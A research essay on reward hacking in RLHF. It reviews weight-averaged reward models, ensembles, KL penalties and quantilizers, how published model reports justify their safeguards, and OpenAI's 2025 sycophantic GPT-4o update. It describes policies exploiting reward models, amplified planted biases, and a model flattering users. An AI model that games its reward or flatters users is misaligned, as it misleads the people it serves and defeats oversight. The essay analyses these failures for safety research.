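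Earlier work on image classifiers found that the parameters of networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can often be averaged without losing accuracy. There is no obvious reason why this should work, because a neural network's output is not a simple sum of its parameters. Ramé and colleagues confirmed the finding for reward models. Besides saving memory, they wanted a reward model that would cope better with unfamiliar text and inconsistent labels.

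*WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models* tested weight averaging on summaries of Reddit posts. A policy trained with six averaged reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. A large language model judged the comparisons and had also supplied the preference labels for training. The test could therefore detect a policy that exploited differences between the reward model and the judge, but not one that exploited the judge's own biases. Averaging delayed the eventual collapse in quality but did not prevent it. Using ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise peak quality.

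Ramé and colleagues quote the popular form of Goodhart's law, crediting Strathern, to explain why the proxy score is a poor guide to which saved version of a policy to keep. They also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell when discussing text unlike the training data, although the theorem in that paper is about attributes missing from the proxy. Neither citation provides a reason for averaging.

The theory behind the method comes from research on how classifiers handle unfamiliar data. In a simplified model, each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs weights that feature in proportion to p, while averaging their parameters weights it in proportion to p². The table assumes three features that are otherwise equally strong.

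| Feature | Share of runs that learn it | Weight when averaging scores | Weight when averaging parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quirk of some mislabelled examples | 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Subtle sign of quality | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bias toward length | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging parameters nearly eliminates the quirk, which is consistent with an experiment in which WARM memorized fewer wrong labels than an ordinary ensemble. But the length bias goes from two to four times the weight of the subtle sign of quality. Under this model, WARM gives a bias that every run learns more weight relative to anything that only some runs learn. Ramé and colleagues accept that if all the reward models rely on length, WARM will probably do the same. WARM also requires the reward models to start from the same pretrained model, so it can't use the differences between pretraining runs that helped most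 in Eisenstein's experiments.

Google DeepMind, where the WARM researchers worked, later used an improved version of WARM to train Gemma 3, a family of open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using it in reinforcement learning for rewards based on human feedback, alongside rewards from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems. The section on this training cites the WARM paper but gives no reason for averaging the reward models and doesn't mention reward hacking.

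### Later tests

Fu and Xue (October 2026) compared several of these methods in *UMM-RM*, using a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. They combined four reward models by the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, and averaged the parameters of three others as in WARM. Their own method copies parts of one network, trains the copies to specialize, and merges them back into a single reward model. Its two stronger versions generally reached higher gold scores than all four alternatives, but their gold scores still declined after peaking.

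The reward models in this test were weak. On comparisons of helpfulness, the single model chose the preferred answer 44.6% of the time, the three ensembles about 55%, and the best merged model 57.6%, when guessing would get 50%. The gold model had also learned from the same preference data as the proxies, so it may have shared their biases. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the methods would compare with good reward models. It is more informative about how settings spread between papers, since Fu and Xue used a KL coefficient of 0.01 because it had worked in Coste's experiments.

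A harder test starts with biased preference data. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model so that its better answers tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. (Dylan Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the 2020 theorem on incomplete proxies.) A second language model then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the resulting pairs, while only the rejected answer did in about 0.1%.

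When two answers had similar content, a reward model trained on these pairs scored the one that mentioned AI higher 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. The same approach amplified other biases, including sexist claims and promotion of particular brands.

Hahm and colleagues list WARM among the existing methods that failed to solve the problem without lowering answer quality. This is unsurprising under the simplified model behind WARM, in which averaging preserves what every run learns, because nearly every reward model trained on such data would learn to favour the word.

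Part of the problem would remain even with an accurate reward model. The bias also grew when the researchers selected answers with outside reward models that had no preference for the word, because the better answers usually contained it. Combining reward models cannot separate quality from bias if the policy rarely produces one without the other. The setup was artificial, and an ordinary language model may link quality and bias less strongly.

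### Can a theorem predict when an ensemble fails?

Each combination rule turns several scores into one score per response, so the result is itself a proxy, and Skalse's theorem implies that it is almost certainly hackable. The same is true of a single reward model, so the theorem can't show whether five models are better than one, or which errors will remain after their scores are combined.

Gao's formula for regressional Goodhart is more useful here. It gives the share of an apparent gain that is real when the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise. Suppose that k reward models have noise of the same variance, and that the correlation between any two models' errors is c. Averaging their scores multiplies the noise variance by

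c + (1 − c)/k

The table takes the noise in each model to be as large as the variation in the true reward.

| Models averaged | Correlation between errors | Remaining noise variance | Share of the gain that is real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | n/a | 1.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 63% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |

Combining five reward models removes most of the noise if their errors are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of models can remove more than half of it. Laidlaw's theorem on the χ² penalty also supports combining models, because a proxy that correlates better with the true reward needs a weaker penalty. Coste's ensembles and Ramé and colleagues' WARM both needed a weaker KL penalty, but these results came before the theorem. The noise calculation assumes that the errors stay the same size and equally correlated as the policy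 changes, which Eisenstein's experiments give good reason to doubt.

Everitt and colleagues' 2017 result on majority voting comes closest to a condition for when combining reward models fails. Under that result, five reward models could tolerate two bad ones. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because reward models give noisy scores instead of exact ones, and none of the papers by Coste, Eisenstein and Ramé cites it. But it explains what went wrong with the lists in Eisenstein's experiment, where at least three of the five models had learned the same bias.

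A developer can measure disagreement between reward models without new labels, but finding an error that most of the models share requires new judgements from people or from another source that doesn't make the same mistake.

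## Do the reports on released models cite the theory?

Developers of released models seldom cite formal work on proxies when they explain their training choices. Google's report on its first Gemma models cites the hackability paper by Skalse and colleagues, but only where it uses the term "reward hacking". A 2026 report from Amazon is the clearest case of a developer citing outside research to support a choice, but it cites the overoptimization experiments by Gao and colleagues rather than a theorem.

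### Seven accounts of training

The table below covers seven documents. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, and *Gemma* (2024), from Google DeepMind, introduced chat models whose weights anyone can download. *Tulu 3* (2024) comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its data and code as well as its models. Three documents are from 2026: *Mellum2 Technical Report*, from the software company JetBrains; *DeepSeek-V4*; and *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues), which describes Amazon's recipe stage by stage. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an account of a failed update to ChatGPT.

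Each document explains a choice about rewards or safeguards, so readers can check whether a theorem is part of the explanation. The last two columns refer only to the passage containing that explanation.

| Document | Choice | Work cited for it | Role of formal results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues | A second reward model to check the first | Goodhart's law, with no source | Absent; a saying is the reason |
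| Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues | KL penalty | Two earlier OpenAI papers | Absent |
| *Gemma* | A larger model as automatic rater | Amodei (2016), Skalse (2022) | Names the problem |
| *Tulu 3* | KL coefficient found by trying several | No work on proxies | Absent |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Verifiable rewards only | No work on proxies | Absent |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | A language model that grades against rubrics | No work on proxies | Absent |
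| Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues | Training on a reward model comes last | Gao (2022) | Absent; an experiment supports the reason |
| Sycophancy account, OpenAI | New checks before release | No work on proxies | Absent |

Two reports from earlier sections fit the same pattern. The Gemma 3 report cites the WARM paper for its averaged reward models, and the DeepSeek-R1 report cites no theorem for its 400-step limit.

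This non-random sample leans toward developers who publish their weights, includes only one of the large Chinese developers, and has no system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI describes its system cards as accounts of safety testing for big launches, so they are unlikely to justify a KL coefficient, though they may well discuss reward hacking.

A survey of published reports also misses what developers don't publish. Chang and colleagues complain that accounts of post-training often read more like a system card than a recipe someone could follow. Google says it optimized Gemma with a novel reinforcement learning algorithm, but the report doesn't describe it. That algorithm could include a safeguard taken directly from a theorem without anyone outside the company knowing.

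### Gemma: a theorem cited for a term

For the first Gemma models, which had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, Google trained a reward model on people's choices between answers and then optimized the policy against it. To tune the hyperparameters and "additionally mitigate reward hacking", the developers had a larger language model compare the policy's answers with those of a baseline model. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and Skalse's paper after the words "reward hacking".

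*Gemma* describes this kind of comparison in more detail for the earlier fine-tuning stage. The developers collected answers to the same prompts from both models, shuffled them, and had the larger model choose between them, using aids such as written rubrics. In the reinforcement learning stage, the rater's choices helped the developers select settings. If one setting earned a higher reward model score but another won more comparisons, they had reason to keep the second.

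Neither citation supports this remedy. *Concrete Problems* discusses reward hacking only informally. Skalse's theorem applies to the rater as well as the reward model, so it justifies neither adding a rater nor using an ensemble. Skalse and colleagues recommend validating a policy before deploying it, which is close to what Google did, but the sentence in the report cites their paper for the problem and doesn't mention this advice.

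Google could have made a better argument from Taylor's work on quantilizers. Suppose one training run in a thousand happens to produce a policy that fools the rater. If the developers make 20 independent runs and keep the one the rater likes best, they will choose such a policy at most 2% of the time, since picking the best of 20 can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most 20. The reward model, by contrast, influences every update in every run. The argument fails if the rater and the reward model share a bias, for instance toward long answers, because training on the reward model would then often produce policies that fool the rater.

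Google also had human evaluators compare its final candidates with a Mistral model. On about 1,000 prompts covering creative writing, coding and following instructions, an updated 7-billion-parameter version won 61.2% of comparisons with a Mistral model of similar size, counting ties as half a win. This is good evidence about the finished model, but it doesn't measure how much reward hacking the automatic rater prevented, because there was no version tuned without the rater.

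### Llama 2: a saying as the reason

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2's chat version, one for helpfulness and one for safety, using more than a million of its own comparisons along with public data. It developed five successive versions of the chat model. To save money and time, it first judged candidates by reward model score, then had human evaluators assess the major versions.

The scores agreed well with people's ratings on a seven-point scale. Even so, Touvron and colleagues state the popular form of Goodhart's law and give it as their reason for also scoring the models with a second, more general reward model, trained on various public preference datasets. They had not yet seen the two measures diverge, and suggested that the repeated updates might be helping to prevent it.

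Goodhart's law matters more here than Skalse's theorem does in the Gemma report, because the developers give it as their reason for having a second measure. It does not specify what that measure should be or how large a gap should worry them, and the passage gives no threshold.

The check was also weaker than it sounds because Meta had trained its own reward models partly on public preference data, so they probably shared some biases with the model used to check them. If both models overrated long answers, their scores could have risen together while the answers got worse.

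Other results in the report suggest a milder problem. By the scores of Meta's reward models, the chat model beat ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety from the third version on. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human evaluators, working from a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model in 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and called 31.5% ties, leaving 32.5% for ChatGPT.

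These figures are hard to compare because the prompts differ, and Meta's reward models may have favoured the style of the model trained on them. But regressional Goodhart would produce the same pattern, even while the model is still improving.

The suggestion about repeated updates is plausible. Meta collected new comparisons every week, and used its latest models to generate the answers, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on text from a newer policy. Gao's formula for best-of-n gives a rough idea of the benefit. (It suits Llama 2 fairly well, since the early versions learned from the highest-scoring of several sampled answers.) One round of optimization over a distance d gives a gold score of αd − βd². Splitting the same distance into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, gives

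gold score = αd − βd²/k

Five rounds would therefore cut the loss to a fifth if α and β stay the same. Gao's paper had been public for nine months when Meta released Llama 2, but the passage that suggests this explanation cites neither Gao nor the theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that supports revising a proxy.

Meta also had a more independent check. In each new round of data collection, annotators saw answers from both the new model and the previous one, which gave the developers a human comparison of the two at no extra cost.

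The remaining safeguards came from earlier practice. Touvron and colleagues cite OpenAI's summarization and InstructGPT papers for the observation that a KL penalty stabilizes training and reduces reward hacking. They set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, without deriving either value. They ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

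### Overoptimizing a correct reward

*Tulu 3* doesn't cite Goodhart's law at the relevant point, but this probably doesn't mean that the team was unaware of it. The paper's first author, Nathan Lambert, later discussed the law in a textbook on RLHF.

The last stage of Tülu 3's training used verifiable rewards on about 30,000 prompts, all mathematics problems or instructions that a program could check. The developers tried KL penalty coefficients from 0.1 down to 0.01, and 0.001 in some experiments. Under the heading "Overoptimization Happens", they report that a weaker penalty let the policy move further from the starting model and usually lowered its average score across all benchmarks. In one set of runs, though, the policy that moved furthest had the best average. They tested saved versions at regular intervals and picked the final small model by its results in mathematics and instruction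 following.

Some runs of the small model solved 89.4% of the GSM8K word problems, compared with 87.6% for the version the developers released, but those runs tended to do worse on other tests. The reward presumably scored nearly every answer correctly, but it left out everything else the model could do. This differs from the usual case, in which a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about rewards with this kind of omission, but the developers attribute the decline to divergence from the starting model and cite no theory for it.

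They also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable rewards, but they advise against it because the results were noisier than with verifiable rewards alone.

The institute's next models relied even less on reward models. Tülu 3 had still used one to initialize PPO's critic. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter version needed no reward model in this stage because it had switched to GRPO, which has no critic. The switch removed the component that theorists worry about, but it was made without appeal to Goodhart's law. *Olmo 3* (2025) kept the same sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which it again based on GRPO.

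*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) dates the general spread of verifiable rewards in post-training to DeepSeek-R1 and the releases that followed. Developers give practical reasons for using them. *Mellum2 Technical Report* says that a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training data, so the team did not have to train a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". This concern is about learning efficiently, since independent noise alone does not make optimization harmful.

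### When the policy is also the judge

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. DeepSeek trained R1 briefly against preference-based reward models on some of these tasks. For V4, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with a *generative reward model*, a language model that reasons about an answer and grades it against a written rubric. The policy itself does the grading, and reinforcement learning improves its grading and its answering together.

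*DeepSeek-V4* gives the cost of human annotation and the quality of the scores as reasons for the change. It calls the grading highly robust and says the method needs only a small, varied set of human labels. The passage doesn't mention reward hacking or cite any formal work on it.

The results on ensembles suggest caution about using the policy as its own judge. Combining reward models helps when their errors differ, but here the judge and the policy share all their parameters. If the policy has learned a false claim, it will probably accept that claim when it grades its own answer. A rubric helps more when it lists specific facts or requirements than when it calls for a general judgement of quality.

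DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined more than ten of them into one model by *on-policy distillation*. The final model generates its own answers, and training minimizes a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists. In RLHF, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model while it is trained to maximize a reward. This stage has no separate reward to exploit because the KL divergences are the whole objective, but the final model can still copy bad behavior the specialists learned. DeepSeek chose distillation because merging parameters, or training on all the tasks at once, often lowers performance.

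### Rufus-Air: an experiment as the reason

Amazon's recipe has eight stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning and ending with RLHF. Chang and colleagues mostly put stages with checkable rewards before those with softer rewards. They write, citing Gao and colleagues, that a learned reward is especially vulnerable to reward hacking, so they ran RLHF last. They think this order shortens the time spent optimizing a reward the policy can game.

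The cited experiments by Gao show that prolonged optimization against a reward model can do harm, which is a good reason to keep the stage short but not to put it last. Amazon released the version from iteration 29 of this stage, and 29 iterations expose the policy to the reward model for just as long wherever the stage comes in the sequence. Putting it last does mean that no other stage starts from a policy that has already learned to exploit the reward model, but it also means that no later stage can repair the damage.

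Chang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments and the computing budget shaped the sequence, and that although it worked, they have not shown it to be the best. They also made an exception for instruction following, which they trained early even though a language model judged the results. The policy already did most of what the judge rewarded, so they saw little room for gaming.

The developers chose most details of the RLHF stage by experiment. Training on one unfiltered set of prompts made the model worse at coding and instruction following. With another set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning got worse. The developers settled on about 76,000 filtered prompts and a penalty for long answers. They also tracked the reward on a separate set of prompts, but the scores came from the same reward model used in training, so this could not have shown whether the policy was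 exploiting that model.

The better evidence is from Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which a different language model judges the answers. The win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while the other benchmarks monitored during the stage moved by at most 1.3 points.

The recipe also included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 in the stage that trained the model to search the web. The developers kept it because the policy's entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without it but only to 0.94 with it. Their reason was therefore stability, as it was for Ring-Zero's developers.

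### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

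OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how a new signal can have this effect without any change to the old one. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 2.0 and a flattering answer 1.5, while user feedback scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If feedback is weighted at 0.5, the honest answer wins 2.10 to 1.95. At a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins 2.4 to 2.2. The preference flips at a weight of about 0.71, and a developer who doesn't measure flattery has no way to notice the change.

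OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did a small user trial. OpenAI's measures in such trials include the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward was based on. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test that counts approval, so the trial was a poor check on this reward. Meta's second reward model had a similar weakness, since it was trained on some of the same kinds of data as the first.

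Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Goodhart's law describes the failure well, but OpenAI doesn't mention it or any formal work. None of the theorems in earlier sections would have given the right weight for user feedback. OpenAI mostly responded by changing how it approves releases. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good.

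## Did theory guide practitioners, or explain their choices afterwards?

Developers mostly describe trial and error when they explain their RLHF design choices in public. But several of the people who brought RLHF to language models had spent years talking with theorists, so theory may have influenced them through conversations that don't appear in their papers' reference lists.

### The case for trial and error

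Nathan Lambert, first author of the Tülu 3 paper, gives the fullest account from a practitioner. In *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Interconnects, he placed RLHF in the "deep learning is alchemy camp", among methods that work before anyone can explain them. He wrote it around the time of a machine learning conference where many companies credited particular products to clever reward design, but only off the record.

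Lambert writes in his textbook that many techniques for restraining training appear in one model and disappear from the next. In *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course (2026), he calls most of them "scaffolding". For example, InstructGPT's developers saw scores on public language benchmarks fall during RLHF, so they added a term that rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text.

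The KL coefficient β follows the same pattern. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence. The idea came from within reinforcement learning, where a version of PPO published in 2017 doubled or halved its own KL coefficient to stay near a target. PPO's penalty limits each update, whereas Ziegler's limits the total drift from the frozen reference model. Ziegler's controller also changed β more slowly, taking at least 35 steps to double it. Developers later went back to a small fixed β, and TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its controller.

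Many have now dropped the penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Lambert and his colleagues tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. It made collapses in training less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. (Lambert reports the same of Kimi K2, which Ackermann and colleagues list among the models that kept the penalty.)

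For agents, Lambert thinks a different kind of drift has become the main problem. The software that generates an agent's text and the software that trains it assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and the policy may change before a long task finishes. This mismatch would remain even with a perfect reward. In TMax, training became less stable when agents took more than 10 turns, but not when they took fewer than 5. Developers now limit the mismatch directly, for instance by ignoring tokens on which the two sets of probabilities differ too much.

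John Schulman, who helped create PPO and worked on RLHF at OpenAI, said in a 2022 interview on the podcast Talk RL that he debugs large training runs by looking at how well the critic predicts rewards, how many samples PPO clips, and the KL divergence between the policy before and after an update. He said that data quality often matters more than details of the algorithm. He also described RLHF updates as fairly small because pretrained models are already so good that they don't need to change much. That is a reason for limited optimization even when the reward has no flaws.

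Practitioners also choose among saved versions of a model by comparing test scores. According to the ninth lecture in the RLHF Book course, the Olmo 3 team released a version that scored better in mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of the versions that did best on chat benchmarks judged by a language model. The team evidently distrusted one proxy, but it responded by consulting other benchmarks.

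These accounts are good evidence that developers tune their settings by experiment, but weaker evidence about where the methods came from, because practitioners also simplify the history. Lambert traces the KL penalty to dialogue agents, although Jaques and colleagues had first used it for melodies and molecules. Practitioners' beliefs can also conflict with experimental results. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, but Gao and colleagues found no such benefit. Their result may depend on the training settings, so Lambert could still be right about other systems.

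### What the inventors of RLHF already knew

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the best evidence for the opposing view, that theory guided practitioners, because it appeared three years before OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-2. It lists five research problems, including reward hacking, and uses a cleaning robot as its running example. If the designer notices that cleaning success goes with bleach consumption and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. The paper attributes this to Goodhart's law. It also warns that a learned reward function may be vulnerable if it has "pathologically high values along at least one dimension", which describes fairly well what later happened to reward models.

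Several of their suggested remedies resemble measures that developers of language models adopted or tested later.

| Suggestion in 2016 | Later measure in RLHF |
|---|---|
| Learn a baseline policy from demonstrations and limit how far the agent explores from it | KL penalty toward a fine-tuned reference model |
| Combine several rewards by their average, minimum or quantiles | Reward model ensembles |
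| Cap the maximum reward | Bounded rewards |
| Train a fixed reward function in advance by supervised learning | Reward models |

Amodei and colleagues even anticipated some of the limitations. They wrote that a cap can stop strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff but can't stop the robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt. Eight years later, *Catastrophic Goodhart* proved a result about the first kind of failure. Amodei and colleagues also warned that some bad behaviour might affect all of the combined rewards at once. Eisenstein and colleagues found this in 2023, when ensembles learned to favour lists.

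The resemblance is weakest for the KL penalty. The suggestion about a baseline policy comes from a section on safe exploration, which discusses the danger that a robot helicopter will crash while trying something new. An agent would face that danger even with a perfect reward. For a similar idea about limiting side effects, Amodei and colleagues cite work on reachability analysis and robust policy improvement, from control and reinforcement learning. They offer their ideas about rewards as preliminary suggestions and don't derive any of them from a theorem.

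But they knew the theoretical work and wanted to move beyond it. They describe earlier research on reward hacking as mostly theoretical and call for experiments that induce it and test solutions. They say the work at MIRI, where Jessica Taylor developed quantilizers, addresses some of the same issues at a more philosophical level.

The acknowledgments show more contact between theorists and practitioners than the citations do. Amodei and colleagues thank Taylor, Victoria Krakovna, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger for feedback or discussions. Between them, these four wrote or co-wrote four of the five main formal accounts of bad proxies from 2015 to 2022: quantilizers, corrupted reward channels, incomplete proxies and hackability. Amodei and colleagues also thank Geoffrey Irving, who later started the OpenAI team that fine-tuned language models on human preferences. Amodei, Christiano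 and Irving co-authored Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper, which cites none of this formal work.

The researchers who brought the KL penalty to RLHF had very probably heard of quantilizers, since MIRI had published its summary seven months before *Concrete Problems*. Only one of the four formal accounts existed by then, so the theorists behind the other three may have taken ideas from the practical paper.

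### Why OpenAI built RLHF

Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, gave his own history of the project in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the approach in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it toward actions that people rated highly. He contrasted this with attempts to specify human values formally or to define notions such as low impact.

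When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered starting with feedback generated by an algorithm. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. An early attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to expand. Irving's larger team started in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019.

Christiano expected RLHF to run into difficulties because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI system does. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study more ambitious methods, in which AI systems help people judge those consequences. These theoretical concerns guided practice, since they explain why the team built RLHF at all, but they were informal arguments about human oversight. Christiano says that much of the older alignment research addressed only some of the problems RLHF solves and missed the important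 ways in which it fails. He doesn't mention the KL penalty or explain how the team chose its settings.

In the Talk RL interview, Schulman agreed with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had been on his doctoral committee, that a powerful agent should remain uncertain about what people want. He called OpenAI's work "a practical implementation" of getting toward that behaviour. The standard RLHF algorithm falls well short of that behaviour because it treats the reward model's single score as correct. Using an ensemble of reward models and penalising disagreement between them comes closer to Russell's proposal, but the researchers who tested this on language models in 2023 drew on other sources. Russell's theory may well have influenced Schulman's goal, but it is barely reflected in the training objective.

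### A KL penalty is not quite a quantilizer

In an online discussion about the risk that a trained system would exploit its overseer's weaknesses, Christiano suggested something like quantilizing, in the form of a KL constraint that keeps the policy near an attempted imitation of a person. He thought this might help but seemed tricky, and he was more concerned with fixing the weaknesses themselves. A central figure in RLHF therefore saw the KL constraint and quantilizers as related, but his remark doesn't show that the team got the penalty from quantilizers, and Ziegler and colleagues credit Jaques.

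*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on an alignment forum, relates KL divergence, χ² divergence and quantilizers more precisely. Rényi divergence is a family of measures indexed by a number called the order. Higher orders give more weight to responses whose probability has risen sharply. At order 1, it is KL divergence. At order 2, it is the logarithm of 1 plus the χ² divergence, which Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for RLHF in 2024. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the new and old probabilities, which is the quantity a quantilizer caps.

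| Change from the reference model | Order 1 (KL) | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| A disastrous reply, from one in a billion to one in a hundred | 0.15 | 11.5 | 16.1 |

A quantilizer raises the probability of every response it keeps by the same factor, so its score is the same at every order. The score for the disastrous reply depends heavily on the order. OpenAI's penalty uses the lowest of these three orders.

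There were sensible reasons for that choice even if the team had quantilizers in mind. One is convenience, because a developer can estimate KL divergence from a sample of responses, while the largest ratio may belong to a response too rare to appear in any sample.

The other reason is that a cap also blocks useful changes. In an example from the post on Rényi divergence, an AI system imitates a person filling in a puzzle but usually fails to solve it. If the imitation succeeds once in 10,000 tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that to only 1 in 100. A policy that always solves the puzzle has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats, within the roughly 10 nats that OpenAI later reported as typical for reinforcement learning. But a policy allowed to diverge that far may reach the answer in a way no person would, and the guarantee against hidden harm no longer holds.

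### Would developers have made the same choices anyway?

Citations can understate or overstate theory's influence. Ziegler et al. had contact with theorists that their reference list doesn't show. The RLHF Book lecture on overoptimization, by contrast, cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell beside a remark that misaligned models do more harm as society relies on them more. Their theorem, about resources and attributes missing from a proxy, doesn't specifically support that remark. The same lecture calls the KL penalty "the main lever in practice" but gives no theorem for it.

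The KL penalty would almost certainly exist even if nobody had proved anything about bad proxies. Control theory and PPO already had versions of it. It could also have come from offline reinforcement learning, which has its own reasons for staying near the data. Schulman regards RLHF as a kind of offline learning because the reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. A developer might also want the penalty simply to preserve the reference model's style, which is the intuition Lambert gives for it.

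Early stopping is an even clearer case, because machine learning researchers routinely use it to prevent overfitting, which can happen even if the measure of success is perfect.

In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, Bai and colleagues applied the ordinary method for detecting overfitting to the reward model. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and used the other to check it. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first no longer carried over to the second. This method can expose a quirk that one reward model picked up from its half of the data, but not a bias that both models share.

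Reward model ensembles would probably also exist without the theory. Statisticians had long combined estimates, and Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that researchers on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning were already optimizing the worst case or penalizing variance. Those researchers were concerned with an agent's performance rather than disagreement among reward models, but the mathematics is easy to adapt. Krueger read a draft of the 2016 paper and, seven years later, co-wrote the first major test of these rules on language models. The earlier paper may have influenced the later one, although the later one credits other work.

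Theory's influence on optimization budgets is harder to judge. A team worried only about overfitting might see the score still rising on new prompts and conclude that it could safely continue. It would see a reason to stop only if it suspected the reward model itself. A developer could come to that suspicion without the formal results, either from Goodhart's law or by reading the output, as Jaques and colleagues did with their molecule generator.

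### What researchers measure and what they call it

Goodhart's law seems to have had more effect on how researchers describe and measure RLHF than on how they design it. OpenAI began its 2022 post on the law by saying that it has to grapple with the problem, and attributed the eventual fall in the true objective to Goodhart's law. By Lambert's account, Schulman opened a conference talk with the law the following year. In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as "a chain of approximations", each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get.

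The idea offers a practical way to diagnose errors. Lambert, drawing on the talk, lists three kinds: a reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may overfit the comparisons it learns from, or the policy may train too hard against it. A larger reward model should help with the first, more comparisons with the second, and a shorter run or a stronger penalty with the third. But the causes are difficult to separate, and Lambert says researchers still don't know which of them produces familiar faults such as flattery and needless apologies.

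Schulman's priorities agree with the theory on one point. In the Talk RL interview, he worried less about random noise in people's ratings, which a larger dataset can offset, than about consistent biases such as a preference for long answers. Gao's formula for regressional Goodhart, published the same year, similarly implies that independent noise makes the true gain smaller than the apparent gain but never makes further optimization harmful. Schulman co-wrote the paper that presents it, so the mathematics may have shaped his opinion, but in the interview he explained his view by describing how labelers behave.

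Measuring optimization by KL divergence also brings practice close to theory. An OpenAI post illustrates the measure with a procedure that keeps drawing responses until one falls in a chosen set. The resulting KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the chance that a single draw falls in the set. If the set contains the top-scoring 1% of responses, the procedure is a quantilizer with q = 0.01, although the post doesn't call it one.

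A shared measure lets researchers compare runs, but it can also lead them to trust the number more than they should. In his newsletter post, Lambert describes KL divergence as a proxy for measurement on top of a proxy for training, and asks whether it captures how much a model has changed. Practitioners now also use it for simpler purposes. In the textbook, he says that researchers watch it closely because a very large value can reveal a bug or a broken model.

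### When theorists study RLHF

By 2022, practice was also influencing theory. The hackability paper by Skalse and colleagues cites experiments with human feedback on Atari games and summaries. Its definition applies to any proxy, with or without a language model, so these experiments probably did more to motivate the problem than to shape the proof.

Other theorists studied RLHF's own methods. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) examines what a KL limit can guarantee when the reference model is a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person. The imitator starts with a range of hypotheses about how the person acts and updates them on examples, so it can't completely rule out an action merely because it has never seen the person take it.

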